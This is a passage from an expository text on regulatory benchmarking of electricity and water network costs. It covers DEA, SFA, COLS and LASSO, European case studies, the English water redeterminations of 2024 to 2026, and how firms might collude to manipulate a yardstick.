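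Kuosmanen and Johnson (2020) point out in *Conditional Yardstick Competition in Energy Regulation* that a firm can improve its score by investing too much if only operating costs count. Suppose it replaces an old line that costs 1 million a year to repair with a new one that costs 1.5 million a year in depreciation and interest. The service now costs 0.5 million more a year, but the firm's measured costs fall by 1 million. Comparing total costs removes this incentive but holds the firm responsible for events it can't control. A distributor that builds an expensive line to a factory will look inefficient if the factory closes a few years later. Pollitt adds that German and Dutch networks have had trouble with investments made ahead of demand, because the spending lowers a company's score before the new customers arrive.

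Since 2016 Finland has used a compromise that Kuosmanen and Johnson helped to design. Its regulator compares firms' operating costs while allowing for the capital each firm already has, so a firm can no longer improve its score by buying equipment instead of making repairs. But the regulator has to estimate how much capital reduces operating costs, which takes a lot of data. Finland had 87 local distributors in 2018, and a country with only six could hardly make the same estimate.

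Regulators also leave out some costs altogether, such as property taxes, and let companies pass them on to customers. In the countries Agrell and Bogetoft know in detail, it is not uncommon for only 60 to 70 percent of costs to be subject to incentives.

### Making the accounts comparable

Companies keep their books differently. When Ofgem prepared its 2005–10 price control for Britain's distributors, it found that they allocated the cost of repairing network faults differently, so it added all fault costs to operating costs before comparing them. It then adjusted for one-off items, overheads and other differences. Ofgem's *Electricity Distribution Price Control Review* (2004) shows that United Utilities in north-west England and NEDL in the north-east both had costs of £43 million before the adjustments. Afterwards, United Utilities had £70 million and NEDL £41 million. The total for all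 fourteen companies rose by less than 4 percent, but the figure for United Utilities rose by more than 60 percent. That change is much larger than most differences in efficiency, so a mistake at this stage could easily matter more than anything the regulator does later.

Every company can also point to something unusual about its territory. Ofgem accepted only two such claims in its main comparison, higher wages in London and the very sparse population of northern Scotland. Pollitt mentions an argument against the first, that better-paid workers may also get more done. He also observes that adjustments almost always favour the companies, which have no reason to report the conditions that keep their costs low.

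A regulator can correct for such differences before estimating the model, within the model, or afterwards by adjusting the scores. Frontier Economics' *Benchmarking techniques and practices for electricity and natural gas network operators* (2023), written for the Dutch regulator, recommends the first two. If the model leaves out an important difference, other firms' scores can also be wrong, and adjusting one company's score afterwards doesn't fix them.

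### Choosing the cost drivers

Typical cost drivers for a distributor are its number of customers, the length of its lines, peak demand and the area it serves. Adding more drivers makes firms look more efficient, and a small example shows why. In the example, three distributors each spend 100 million a year. Each firm's efficiency score is the lowest cost of doing its job, judging from the observed firms, divided by what it actually spent. A score of 1 is the best possible and lower scores are worse, the reverse of the efficiency ratio.

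| Firm | Customers (thousands) | Lines (km) | Score, customers only | Score, customers and lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 80 | 2,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| C | 70 | 1,200 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

If the benchmark counts only customers, firm A's costs imply that 80,000 customers can be served for 80 million, so B seems to waste 20 million. If the benchmark also counts line length, A is no longer a fair comparison for B, because a scaled-down A with 80,000 customers would have only 800 kilometres of line. No other firm runs 2,000 kilometres of line for less than B, so B scores 1. A mixture of 37 percent of A and 42 percent of B could still do firm C's job for less, serving 70,000 customers over 1,200 kilometres for 78 million.

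No score can fall when the regulator adds a driver in this way, because a cheaper rival now has to match the firm in one more respect. Even a driver unrelated to costs can raise scores. B would also have scored 1 if the extra column had been the number of churches in its area. Similarly, adding an irrelevant variable to a regression brings predicted costs closer to actual ones. So the regulator cannot judge from higher scores alone whether it has corrected an unfair score for B or excused B's inefficiency. It also needs engineering knowledge and statistical tests. One warning sign is that costs in the model appear to fall as the network gets longer.

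Regulators with few firms to compare often combine several cost drivers into one. Ofgem's models for 2023–28 use weighted averages of customer numbers, network length, peak demand, faults and asset value. This leaves fewer effects to estimate, but the weights determine which companies look expensive.

### Four ways to estimate the benchmark

The simplest method is an average-cost yardstick. The regulator divides the industry's total cost by its total output and allows every firm that amount per unit. Good and bad luck partly cancel out in the average, though each firm still bears its own luck. The method works with few firms because it doesn't require estimating a frontier. But any difference between firms that the output measure doesn't capture becomes a profit or a loss. The industry average also includes the firm's own costs, so a firm with 30 percent of the output gets back 30 percent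 of any waste when the regulator next updates the average.

Corrected ordinary least squares (COLS) begins with a regression line:

predicted cost = α + β × cost driver

Ordinary least squares picks the α and β that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between actual and predicted costs. The line describes a firm of average efficiency, so the regulator lowers it until it represents an efficient one. If the regulator lowers it all the way to the firm furthest below the line, any luck in that firm's costs affects everyone's target. Stopping earlier, for example at the upper quartile, roughly allows for noise, but the regulator still can't tell whether a particular firm was wasteful or unlucky. With few firms, the regulator can use COLS if it keeps to one or two cost drivers, though its estimates of their effects will be imprecise.

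Stochastic frontier analysis (SFA) tries to separate luck from waste. It splits the gap between a firm's cost and the frontier into two parts:

cost = α + β × cost driver + v + u

Here v is noise, which can raise or lower costs, and u is inefficiency, which can only raise them. Nobody can observe the two separately, so SFA estimates them from how firms' costs are distributed around the line. Noise alone would spread firms evenly on both sides, while inefficiency creates a longer tail on the expensive side. That tail can disappear by chance in a small sample, so SFA needs a large one. SFA can also count heterogeneity as inefficiency. If the model leaves out terrain, three companies with difficult terrain can lengthen the tail just as three badly run companies would.

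Data envelopment analysis (DEA) is the method behind the three-firm table. For a firm with cost c₀ and outputs y₀, a computer looks for the cheapest mixture of observed firms that produces at least as much of everything. It chooses a share λⱼ of each firm j, none of them negative, to make θ as small as possible while

Σ λⱼcⱼ ≤ θc₀ and Σ λⱼyⱼ ≥ y₀ for every output

The smallest θ is the firm's score. The regulator doesn't have to assume any formula linking costs to drivers, and it can see which firms make up the mixture. Pollitt recalls a manager who insisted that no other firm was comparable, then admitted to already using the one DEA had picked for comparison.

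Basic DEA makes no allowance for noise, so a bookkeeping error at a firm on the frontier lowers the score of every firm measured against it. When there are few firms, DEA also scores some firms too high, because many have no real peers and score 1 by default. A rule of thumb in Frontier Economics' report is to have at least three times as many firms as inputs and outputs combined, so six firms are enough for one cost and one driver.

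Researchers have tested these methods on artificial data in which they knew each firm's true efficiency. Frontier Economics reviews three such studies and finds that no method is always best. In one study, SFA did best on average and DEA did less well. In another, taking the higher of the DEA and SFA scores gave the best results.

### Where to set the target

Suppose a COLS model gives six firms efficiency ratios of 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 1.03, 1.06 and 1.10. The upper quartile lies a quarter of the way from the second-best ratio to the third, so by linear interpolation it is

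0.95 + 0.25 × (0.98 − 0.95) = 0.9575

A firm with a predicted cost of 100 may then charge customers 95.75. If the best firm disappears and the predictions stay the same, the upper quartile is the second-best of the remaining five, and the allowance rises to 98. The table compares this with other possible targets.

| Target | Allowance with six firms | Allowance without the best firm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
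| Average | 100.3 | 102.4 | 2.1 |
| Upper quartile | 95.75 | 98.0 | 2.25 |
| 85th percentile | 93.75 | 96.8 | 3.05 |
| Best firm | 90.0 | 95.0 | 5.0 |

A tougher target saves customers more but depends more on a single firm. At the upper quartile, four of the six firms have to cut their costs. If the best firm's 0.90 comes from an easy territory that the model doesn't account for, all four have to cut too much.

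In practice the regulator would also re-estimate the model without the missing firm. If every prediction rises by the same percentage, every ratio falls proportionately and the allowance stays at 98. With several cost drivers, some firms' predictions change more than others', and so do their allowances.

The usual version of SFA, by contrast, would give all six firms a perfect score, although the most expensive has a ratio 22 percent higher than the cheapest. It would find no sign of inefficiency because the ratios extend slightly further below the average than above it.

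Jamasb and Pollitt (2000), in *Benchmarking and Regulation of Electricity Transmission and Distribution Utilities*, recommend frontier targets in the early years of a reform, when the priority is to close large gaps between firms. They consider averages suitable when firms have fairly similar costs, or when there are too few firms or too little data to estimate a frontier. An average would usually suit a group of six firms, unless the gaps between them are too large for noise to explain.

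### How fast firms must catch up

The regulator then converts the score into a yearly cut in revenue, called the X factor. Leaving out inflation, Agrell and Bogetoft write the revenue of firm k in year t as

R(t) = C(0) × (1 − x − xₖ)ᵗ

where C(0) is its cost at the start, x is the frontier shift and xₖ is the extra yearly cut that this firm needs to catch up. Regulators usually take x from past productivity growth. It is currently 1 percent a year in Great Britain and 0.91 percent in Germany.

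Theory does not determine xₖ. Suppose a firm spends 100 and has a score of 0.80, and the frontier shifts by 1 percent a year. A strict regulator cuts the firm's revenue to 80 in the first year and by 1 percent a year after that, which allows it 392 over five years. A more patient regulator gives the firm five years to close half the gap, cutting its revenue by 3 percent a year, which allows it 457. The difference of 65 is more than twice the effect of raising the firm's score from 0.80 to 0.85 under the strict approach, so companies have at least as much reason to argue about the timetable as about the model.

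Denmark's first scheme gave distributors one year to remove their measured inefficiency, the Netherlands gave three and Germany ten. A longer timetable protects a firm wrongly scored as inefficient, but customers of a firm that really is inefficient pay for its waste for longer.

### Great Britain

Great Britain's fourteen distribution networks now belong to six owners. In the 2005–10 review, Ofgem used COLS with a single combined cost driver and one year of data, set the target at the upper quartile, and checked the results against DEA and SFA.

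Pollitt puts United Utilities' comparable operating costs at £67.1 million, slightly below the figure in Ofgem's table. The benchmark cut them to £54.8 million, or 82 percent of Pollitt's figure. Ofgem then added back costs outside the comparison, mainly local property taxes, which brought the operating allowance to £67.0 million. The company's total allowed revenue still rose, from £205.2 million to £220.9 million.

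The benchmark applied to only about a third of the company's revenue. Changing the efficiency score by 5 percent would have changed revenue by £3.4 million, while changing the rate of return by one percentage point would have changed it by £9.2 million. Customers can therefore lose more from a small error in the rate of return than they save from a strict benchmark.

For 2023–28 Ofgem compares total costs. It gives half the weight to three regression models and half to separate comparisons of individual activities. The target rises from the 75th to the 85th percentile over three years. Some of the data are forecasts to 2028, and Pollitt concludes that companies' actual costs now play a much smaller role in setting X. When gas distributors challenged the 85th percentile in their own price control, the CMA found that Ofgem was not wrong to use it. Frontier Economics cautions that the legal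 grounds for such appeals are narrow, so the decision did not fully endorse the method.

Pollitt thinks benchmarking was very successful in Britain at first because the newly privatised companies were very inefficient. He also thinks companies trusted the process, especially the data cleaning, because Ofgem discussed it with them at length.

### The Netherlands

The Dutch energy regulator tried a much harsher version in 2000. It applied DEA to 19 distributors without checking the results against another method or making general adjustments for local conditions. Companies had three years to remove all their measured inefficiency. Their only protection was a cap on X of 8 percent a year, which still allowed a total cut of 22 percent.

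The companies took legal action in 2001, and the competition authority overturned the decisions the following year. The dispute led to about 300 court cases, which surprised Pollitt because the companies were publicly owned. He blames the rushed timetable, poor relations with the companies and a lack of explanation. DEA was also risky with so few firms because it treats every unexplained difference as waste, and the regulator had left out local conditions.

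The regulator then replaced individual frontier scores with average cost. For 2022–26 it divided the total costs of the six remaining distributors by a combined measure of their output, and a company that spent less than the average per unit could keep the difference. This is close to Shleifer's original scheme, except that the average includes each firm's own costs.

Litigation continued after the change. In 2023 an appeals tribunal ordered the regulator to revise its estimate of future productivity growth because the estimate did not account for the new demands of the energy transition. Nillesen and Pollitt (2026) found that average costs fell at first, largely because the regulator had lowered the permitted return on capital, but have risen since 2017. Costs might have risen faster without the yardstick, but the early fall is weak evidence that the yardstick worked.

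### Germany

Germany has hundreds of distributors, so its regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, could use more demanding methods. It started with 328 electricity companies and kept 205 after removing outliers. The consultants, including Agrell and Bogetoft, had about 250 variables for each company. They settled on eleven cost drivers and tested more than 200 of the other variables to see whether they had missed anything important. During trial runs they published only the overall distribution of scores, so companies had to debate the method before they knew their own results.

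A government ordinance laid down the formula. The regulator calculated four scores for each company, using DEA and SFA with capital costs measured both at book value and on a standardised basis. The final score was the highest of the four, or 60 percent if all were lower:

score = max(DEA book, DEA standardised, SFA book, SFA standardised, 0.60)

The ordinance also stopped companies with unusually low costs from setting the standard for others. One test scored each company against all the others and disqualified it if its score exceeded the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the gap between the upper and lower quartiles. This protects the other companies from data errors, but it can also exclude a company that really is exceptionally good.

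These rules led to mild cost targets. The average score in the first round was 92.2 percent, and 49 companies scored 100. The lowest score was 79.5 percent, so the minimum did not apply to any company. With ten years to catch up, the average company had to cut its costs by less than 1 percent a year. Companies with no more than 30,000 customers could skip the comparison and accept a score of 87.5 percent. In later rounds, the regulator replaced that figure with the average score of the companies it compared.

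Taking the highest of four scores keeps errors in a company's favour and discards most errors against it, and customers pay for this. Agrell and Bogetoft defend the practice by arguing that too harsh a target could cause power cuts that cost customers more than the target saves. The simulation in which the higher of the DEA and SFA scores performed best gives the practice some support. The courts have made the scores more generous still. The decision *Genereller sektoraler Produktivitätsfaktor IV* (2024) refers to an earlier ruling that the regulator must adjust SFA scores so that every company it finds efficient gets 100 percent.

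The average score had reached 95.9 percent by 2024. This suggests companies have moved closer together, but it doesn't show that the industry became cheaper, because the scores only measure companies against one another.

A new system will apply to electricity distributors from 2029. In 2021 the European Court of Justice ruled that German law gave the regulator too little independence. The ordinance had fixed even the statistical methods. In June 2025 the Bundesnetzagentur's *Consultations on methodology determinations for electricity and gas* (2025) proposed keeping both DEA and SFA and shortening the catch-up period to three years. Pollitt, citing the regulator's December announcement, describes a plan to drop DEA, use two SFA scores and raise the minimum to 70 percent. The Bundesnetzagentur (2025) says that all of the country's roughly 900 network operators will be subject to benchmarking,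 directly or indirectly.

The model will also help set allowances between reviews. VKU's *Anwendungshilfe NEST* (2026), a guide from the association of municipal utilities, explains that when one of a distributor's cost drivers changes, the regulator will adjust the distributor's operating allowance by the amount SFA estimates for that driver. If the model overestimates the cost of an extra connection, distributors will collect too much for every connection they add, however efficient they are.

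## Testing whether a benchmark holds: the English water dispute of 2024–2026

If someone else builds a second benchmark from the same data, comparing the two can show how much the first depends on the people who built it. This happened in England in 2025, when five water companies rejected the allowances Ofwat had calculated for them and the CMA replaced Ofwat's cost models with its own.

### Five companies reject their allowances

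In December 2024 Ofwat decided how much each of sixteen companies in England and Wales could collect from customers between 2025 and 2030. It allowed the sector to spend £104 billion, up from £62 billion over the previous five years, largely so that companies could meet new legal requirements. Anglian, Northumbrian, South East, Southern and Wessex, which together supply about 7 million households, rejected their allowances and wanted £2.7 billion more revenue than the £26.6 billion Ofwat allowed. Thames Water also rejected its allowance, but agreed with Ofwat to put its case on hold.

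A company in this position can ask for a redetermination, in which the CMA sets the price control afresh. The CMA's *Final Determinations* (2026) warns that this is not a "one-way bet". Companies have reason to complain only about errors that cost them money, but the CMA can also correct errors that benefited them, and it found a large one.

The benchmark covered most "base" costs, the routine costs of running and maintaining the network. Ofwat had combined the results of 24 regression models for water and 7 for wastewater. Some companies wanted to add or remove particular cost drivers, but the CMA discarded all the models and built a single one for each service. Oxera, a consultancy that advised Anglian and South East, notes in *CMA PR24 water redeterminations* (2026) that the CMA had favoured the opposite approach in a 2015 dispute over Bristol Water, when it found Ofwat's models too statistical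 and too hard to explain in engineering terms. Ofwat had redesigned its models in response.

### How the CMA built its models

For water, the CMA had annual accounts from 2011/12 to 2023/24 for seventeen companies, counting Bristol separately from its owner, which gave it about 220 observations. *Base Costs Modelling*, the CMA's working paper of December 2025, describes how it used them.

It first listed cost drivers that an engineer or economist would expect to matter: company size, wages and energy prices, and local conditions such as population density, pumping height and the complexity of water treatment. This screening keeps out accidental correlations, such as the one with churches in the earlier example.

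Next the CMA merged drivers that move together. The number of properties and the length of water mains have a correlation of about 97 percent, so a regression can hardly separate their effects. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces such drivers with a weighted combination that captures as much of their variation as possible. With two drivers on a common scale, the weights are equal, so the result is in effect an average measure of size. This average kept 98.3 percent of the variation in the two drivers. The CMA merged three measures of population density in the same way.

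Merged drivers are harder to interpret. In the water model, the effect of combined size is −0.683 because the PCA weights happened to be negative, not because larger companies have lower costs. The CMA converted this figure back into separate effects for properties and mains, and found that both raise costs and that their effects add up to slightly more than 1. In a model of this type, that means a company twice as large has slightly more than twice the costs. The CMA instead read it as a sign of some economies of scale, but the error changed no company's allowance.

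The CMA then used LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) to choose among the remaining drivers by how well they predict costs. LASSO picks the effects βⱼ that minimize

Σ (actual cost − predicted cost)² + λ × Σ |βⱼ|

with costs in logarithms. The first term is the one ordinary least squares minimizes. The second is a penalty on every effect, and it pushes weak ones to exactly zero. If the drivers are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the penalty simply moves each effect towards zero by a fixed amount. With a reduction of 0.05, effects of 0.30 and 0.04 become 0.25 and zero, and the second driver drops out.

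A larger λ removes more drivers. To choose λ, the computer leaves out one observation (one company in one year), fits the model to the rest and predicts the missing cost. It repeats this for every observation and keeps the λ that gives the smallest errors. Because the penalty also shrinks the effects of the drivers that remain, the CMA re-estimated those effects by ordinary least squares. It then calculated each company's efficiency ratio over the last five years and set the target at the upper quartile.

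Finally, it tested the model by resampling, or "bootstrapping". It built 5,000 new datasets, each as large as the original, by drawing observations at random and returning each one before the next draw. It then repeated the whole procedure on each dataset. For each of the five companies, the middle half of the resulting water allowances lay within about 5 percent of the median.

LASSO made little difference to which drivers ended up in the final models. It kept all eight of the CMA's candidates for water and seven of the eight for wastewater, dropping only regional wages. Officials had already made almost all the choices when they decided which drivers to put on the list and which to merge.

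The one exclusion was wages, which LASSO dropped from wastewater, where Southern has most of its costs. This was awkward because Southern had asked for extra money to cover high wages in its region, and the CMA had treated that request as met by including wages on the candidate list. Wages were selected in 59 percent of the wastewater resamples, slightly more often than one of the drivers the CMA kept, the share of sewage treated at small works (57 percent). The CMA replied that overlapping drivers can replace one another without much effect on predictions.

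### What went wrong in the provisional version

The CMA's first attempt, published in October 2025, used software that estimates one effect at a time. When two drivers are nearly interchangeable, the one the program estimates first can be credited with the effect of both. The order of the variables could therefore change which ones LASSO selected, and so change the companies' allowances. The CMA had also chosen λ by splitting the data into ten random groups, so the result depended partly on how the data were split. United Utilities, which had accepted Ofwat's decision, reported in *The CMA Provisional Determinations* (2025) that the models were unstable in a wide range of tests.

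In the December version, the CMA switched to least angle regression, a way of computing LASSO that starts with the driver most closely correlated with the unexplained costs and adjusts the effects of all the drivers selected so far together. This meant the order of the variables no longer mattered. The CMA also left out one observation at a time, so the results no longer depended on a random draw.

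The CMA also corrected two reporting errors on its case page, *Water PR24 price redeterminations* (2025). It had swapped the efficiency targets for water and wastewater, and printed the effect of the average size of treatment works as −0.083 instead of +0.083.

The wrong sign mattered to South East, which had asked for extra money because it runs small works, which cost more per litre treated. The CMA had provisionally refused because its model already accounted for the size of works. With the correct sign, however, the model predicted higher costs for companies with larger works, which could only make South East's position worse.

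The CMA left that variable out, estimated the cost of small works separately, and gave £17 million to South East, £13.5 million to Southern and £28 million to Wessex. But the evidence for these sums is fragile. The CMA's *Final Determinations Volume 6* (2026) reports that the effect was no longer statistically significant when the CMA measured it against the water model it used to set allowances, or when it used a simpler measure of size. The same estimate implied that Anglian and Northumbrian, with their larger works, should receive £45.5 million less, but the CMA did not reduce their allowances. Corrections that only add money make the benchmark more generous on average, as does Germany's rule of taking the highest of several scores.

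The change of method changed some allowances substantially. Wessex's allowance for water fell 16.5 percent, from £634 million in October to £529 million in December, although the CMA was still using the same data. Resampling did not show that a change that large was possible, because it measures how much the results vary when the data change and the method stays the same.

### Energy prices and a target that was too easy

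The error in the companies' favour came from energy prices, which rose sharply in the early 2020s. Ofwat had no variable for them in its models and added an uplift afterwards. The models therefore predicted costs as if energy were still cheap, and companies seemed to become inefficient all at once. In water, the average efficiency ratio rose above 1.10.

This weakened the target. Suppose a company at the upper quartile would have a ratio of 0.93 at normal energy prices, and higher energy prices add 6.5 percent to its costs. Its ratio rises to 0.99, so the regulator asks the rest of the industry to spend 1 percent less than predicted instead of 7 percent less. The actual water targets were 1 percent in Ofwat's models and 7 percent in the CMA's. For wastewater, they were 1 percent and 6 percent.

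Once the CMA included an energy price index, the average ratio stayed close to 1. Before any target was applied, the CMA's allowances were 1.5 percent lower than Ofwat's across the sector and 1.0 percent higher for the five companies. After the target, they were 7.1 percent lower across the sector and 4.8 percent lower for the five. Both sets of allowances included money for higher energy prices, so under Ofwat's method companies received both that money and an easier target. Ofwat agreed that leaving out energy prices largely explained the difference.

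The CMA was right that the omission made the target too easy, but it is less certain by how much. The energy index is the same for every company in a given year, so thirteen years of data contain only thirteen different values. If something else, such as more expensive chemicals or ageing pipes, raised costs across the industry after 2020, the estimated effect of energy could include that increase. In the final water model, doubling the index raises predicted costs by about 8 percent, some of which may not be due to energy.

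### How the December and final figures fit together

The December figure of 7.1 percent is a comparison between models, not a cut the sector had to make. The CMA's decision applied only to the five companies. The figure also left out retail costs, sludge treatment, the frontier shift and most of the companies' claims for special circumstances.

The December models reduced the five companies' modelled allowance from £11,280 million to £10,737 million. In the final version it was £10,728 million, a total cut of £552 million, or 4.9 percent. Their total base allowance fell by only £32 million, from £14,524 million to £14,492 million, because other decisions, which Oxera itemizes, restored most of the difference.

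| Change to the five companies' base allowances | £ million |
|---|---|
| New cost models, including the tougher upper-quartile target | −552 |
| Claims that apply across the sector, such as replacing old mains | +181 |
| Claims by individual companies | +210 |
| Remainder, probably from the easier frontier shift | +129 |
| Total | −32 |

The last line before the total is an inference. Oxera estimates that the easier frontier shift was worth about £330 million across all spending, roughly half of which is base costs. That implies about £165 million for base costs, somewhat more than the £129 million, so the CMA and Oxera may divide the costs slightly differently.

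The sector-wide claims show that a benchmark can set funding without specifying the work it covers. Ofwat had reduced some companies' new funding because they had done less work between 2020 and 2025 than it thought their earlier allowances covered. The CMA reversed these reductions, partly because the earlier price control had not specified how much work companies had to do. The CMA also used the industry's past spending, rather than each company's own as Ofwat had, to work out how much network expansion the benchmark already funded.

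The CMA set the frontier shift at 0.7 percent a year instead of Ofwat's 1.0 percent. It found that productivity in the water sector had been roughly flat since 2012, and it also looked at official forecasts for the wider economy. Its figure is higher than the central forecasts, and Oxera notes that the CMA gave no direct calculation for it. But Ofwat's figure had no firmer basis. Ofwat and Ofgem had each cited the other's use of 1 percent to support their own.

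Together, the five companies gained £463 million in revenue, or 17 percent of what they had asked for. More than half of this came from the CMA's decision to raise the rate of return from 4.03 to 4.20 percent. As in Pollitt's example of United Utilities, a small change in the return affected revenue more than a long argument about efficiency did.

The totals also combine very different results for individual companies. Oxera calculated that if the CMA's final models had been applied to every company, Thames's modelled allowance would have fallen by 14.3 percent, or £1.28 billion, while that of tiny Hafren Dyfrdwy would have risen by 9.4 percent. The tougher target explains why most allowances would have fallen, but the differences between companies depend on which cost drivers the modeller chooses and how they enter the model.

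### The companies' objections

Thames Water objected that the CMA's statistics did not account for repeated observations of the same firms. If half of the unexplained variance comes from permanent differences between companies, the formula given earlier implies that 220 observations are equivalent to about 32 independent ones for estimating the effect of a cost driver that never changes. The published standard errors would then be too small by a factor of about 2.6. The estimated effect of pumping stations in the water model, which looks very precise, would be only just distinguishable from zero.

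The CMA had said that other faults in its standard errors were not critical, because it did not use standard errors to set allowances. Its final report still published standard errors that are not corrected for repeated observations of the same company. The CMA's answer is fair for the regression, but repeated observations also affect the tests it did rely on. When a test leaves out one year of Wessex's accounts, the model is still fitted to the other twelve, so the prediction is easier than it would be for an unfamiliar company. Resampling has the same weakness, because each company supplies thirteen observations and the chance that a resample misses a given company is less than one in 200,000.

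Some respondents had tried removing a whole company from the data. The CMA did not consider this a useful test, saying that any test should leave out data systematically and that the merger rules might prevent the loss of a company's data anyway. Neither reason is convincing. Removing each of the seventeen companies in turn is systematic, and the test is meant to show how much one company's peculiarities affect the others' allowances, whether or not that company is about to merge.

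Northumbrian Water (2026) argued that efficiency scores do not measure efficiency alone, and that an upper-quartile target was therefore unjustified. It added that the targets for 2020–25 had been too demanding. Companies did spend substantially more than their allowances in those years, though the CMA attributed this partly to the energy shock. In an earlier round, Ofwat had defended the upper quartile as a standard choice and said it would be inconsistent to relax the target while claiming that the models had improved.

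The CMA acknowledged in its final report that differences between companies, the small number of comparators and the companies' better information than the regulator's may prevent a regulator from measuring efficiency fully. It nonetheless kept the upper quartile as the target, judging that this would protect customers from paying for inefficiency without endangering services. It also found the combined demand of the target and the frontier shift reasonable.

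Northumbrian had the stronger statistical argument. A 7 percent target is not much more than the 6 percent that luck and unmeasured differences alone could produce among seventeen companies, by the earlier estimate. The companies surely differ somewhat in efficiency, so the target isn't necessarily too high, but no one can tell from the model how much of the 7 percent is waste.

Thames also complained that the CMA did not check its model against others. The CMA answered that a single framework is simpler and explains costs better. The framework's typical prediction error was 11 percent smaller than Ofwat's for water and 9 percent smaller for wastewater. But the CMA measured these errors on the same data it had used to build the models, which favours a model that closely fits chance variation in that data. The CMA had also estimated a second version for water, with separate models for treatment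 and distribution, but rejected it because its error was 33.1 instead of 33.0. Averaging the two versions would have barely reduced accuracy and would have made each company's allowance less dependent on one choice of model.

Water UK, the industry's trade association, warned that lower allowances would mean fewer replaced mains, more leaks and more interruptions to supply. It used Ofwat's figure of £300 per metre of new main. At that cost, the £1.66 billion difference between the CMA's December water allowances and Ofwat's would pay for about 5,500 kilometres of mains. For the five companies the CMA was deciding on, the difference was £219 million, enough for 730 kilometres. The CMA replied that there was little robust evidence on the condition of the pipes, and left the question to a separate Ofwat process.

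### The move towards judging companies individually

By then the government was already planning to rely less on models like these. The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the whole sector, published its final report in July 2025. It recommended moving away from mechanical statistical benchmarking and giving more attention to each company's circumstances. The CMA noted the criticism but said it had to decide under the existing law, and that the proposals were meant for later price reviews.

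In January 2026 the government set out plans in a White Paper to abolish Ofwat and create a single regulator for England, which would also take over the drinking water inspectorate and the water work of two environmental agencies. Under the new "supervisory" approach, a team with detailed knowledge of each company would oversee it and decide on its funding. The changes need legislation. In March 2026 the CMA reported that the government still intended to introduce a water reform bill during the current Parliament, with a transition plan due later in the year.

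The White Paper also proposes to replace redeterminations with narrower appeals. This could make errors like the missing energy prices harder to discover. No company would appeal against a target that was too easy, and a body that considers only the points companies raise would probably never look at that target.

Ofwat has already begun to collect more evidence on individual companies. Between March and May 2026 it invited them to apply for extra money to maintain their pipes, sewers and other assets. Ofwat's *cost change draft determination 2026 asset health cross cutting issues appendix* (2026) explains that an independent adviser, Baringa, looked for evidence of problems in each priority class of asset. Ofwat used the findings to judge whether companies needed a large increase in investment.

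Even this process depends on the benchmark. To avoid charging customers twice, Ofwat deducts the cost of work that it thinks a company's base allowance already covers, an adjustment it calls "what base buys". If a company shows that it needs £100 million to replace mains, and Ofwat decides that the base allowance already includes £40 million for this, the company receives another £60 million. But the benchmark predicts only a total, with no separate figure for mains. Water UK objects in *practical approach to what base buys* that this deduction restricts investment even after Ofwat has accepted the need for it. In the 2024 review, the deduction for expanding networks alone came to £256 million in water and £240 million in wastewater.

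### Tests for a benchmark

The dispute suggests several tests that a regulator could run before using a benchmark to set anyone's allowance:

- Changing the order of the variables or the random draw leaves every allowance the same.
- Removing any one company, with all its years of data, has little effect on the others' allowances. With seventeen companies, this takes only seventeen runs.
- The model predicts the costs of companies it has never seen better than a simpler model does.
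- The average efficiency ratio stays near 1 in every year. If all the companies seem to get worse together, the model probably lacks a cost they share.
- Other reasonable models give each company a similar allowance. If they don't, the regulator sets an easier target or examines that company separately.
- The target is clearly tougher than the one that luck and unmeasured differences would produce among equally efficient companies.
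- No company can raise its own allowance by changing its forecasts. The CMA's new model for the cost of removing phosphorus from sewage would struggle here, because it sorts projects into groups partly by the costs that companies themselves predict.

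## Preventing firms from manipulating the yardstick

A benchmark that passes all of these tests on past accounts can still fail once managers know how it works, because they may find ways, alone or with other firms, to raise their allowance without becoming more efficient. The regulator can also ruin the scheme by breaking its commitments.

### When a firm's own costs count

Some regulators, including the Dutch one, replace Shleifer's leave-one-out average with a shared average that includes every firm. The earlier example shows how much this weakens the incentive to save. Each firm sells 100 units and can bring its unit cost down from 10 to c by spending R(c) = 25(10 − c)². Suppose the price is the average unit cost of all n firms, while the transfer still depends only on what the others spent. A firm that lowers its unit cost by 1 also lowers its own price by 1/n, so it keeps only 1 − 1/n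 of the saving. It stops where

50(10 − c) = 100 × (1 − 1/n), which gives c = 8 + 2/n

With two firms, unit cost settles at 9 instead of the efficient 8. With four it settles at 8.5, and with sixteen at 8.125. The loss to society per firm is 100/n², where n is the number of firms, so it falls from 25 with two firms to about 6 with four and 0.4 with sixteen.

If the transfer also averages in the firm's own spending, the firm gets back the same share of what it spends as it loses of what it saves, so it returns to 8. But this works only for spending that appears in the accounts, which excludes effort such as a manager's difficult negotiation with suppliers.

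When firms differ in size, their number can be a poor guide to this problem. *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2015) shows that when large firms count for more in the average, each firm's chosen cost rises with its weight. In the example, a firm with half the weight would stop at 9 even if the comparison included twenty small firms.

A benchmark set by the lowest-cost firm has the same fault in an extreme form. If both firms in the example have costs of 10 and one spends 100 to cut its cost to 8, its own price also drops to 8, so it gains nothing from the spending.

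In an ordinary regression with n firms and k cost drivers, a firm's influence over its own predicted cost averages (k + 1)/n. With three drivers, each extra pound a firm spends raises its own predicted cost by an average of 24 pence if there are seventeen firms and 80 pence if there are five.

A regulator can prevent a firm from manipulating its own yardstick by predicting the firm's cost from the other firms' data alone. Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004), in *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, quote the Dutch energy regulator's view that a leave-one-out average "removes the suppliers' individual incentives for manipulation or misuse", though the regulator added that suppliers would still have them as a group.

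### Why firms would agree to stay inefficient

In the basic model, colluding firms would gain no money. With two firms and a leave-one-out yardstick, firm 1's profit is

100(c₂ − c₁) + R(c₂) − R(c₁)

and firm 2's profit is the same amount with the opposite sign. Joint profit is therefore always zero, and the same is true with more firms. (If sales depend on price, joint profit is zero when costs are equal and negative when they differ.) Two firms that agree to stay at 10 collect a higher price, but their higher costs use up all of it.

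Firms gain a motive to manipulate the yardstick once cutting costs takes effort that nobody pays for. Suppose R(c) measures managers' effort instead of money, so the regulator can't observe it and pays no transfer for it. The table shows each firm's payoff, excluding fixed salaries, with firm 1's listed first.

| | Firm 2 at 8 | Firm 2 at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 at 8 | −100, −100 | 100, −200 |
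| Firm 1 at 10 | −200, 100 | 0, 0 |

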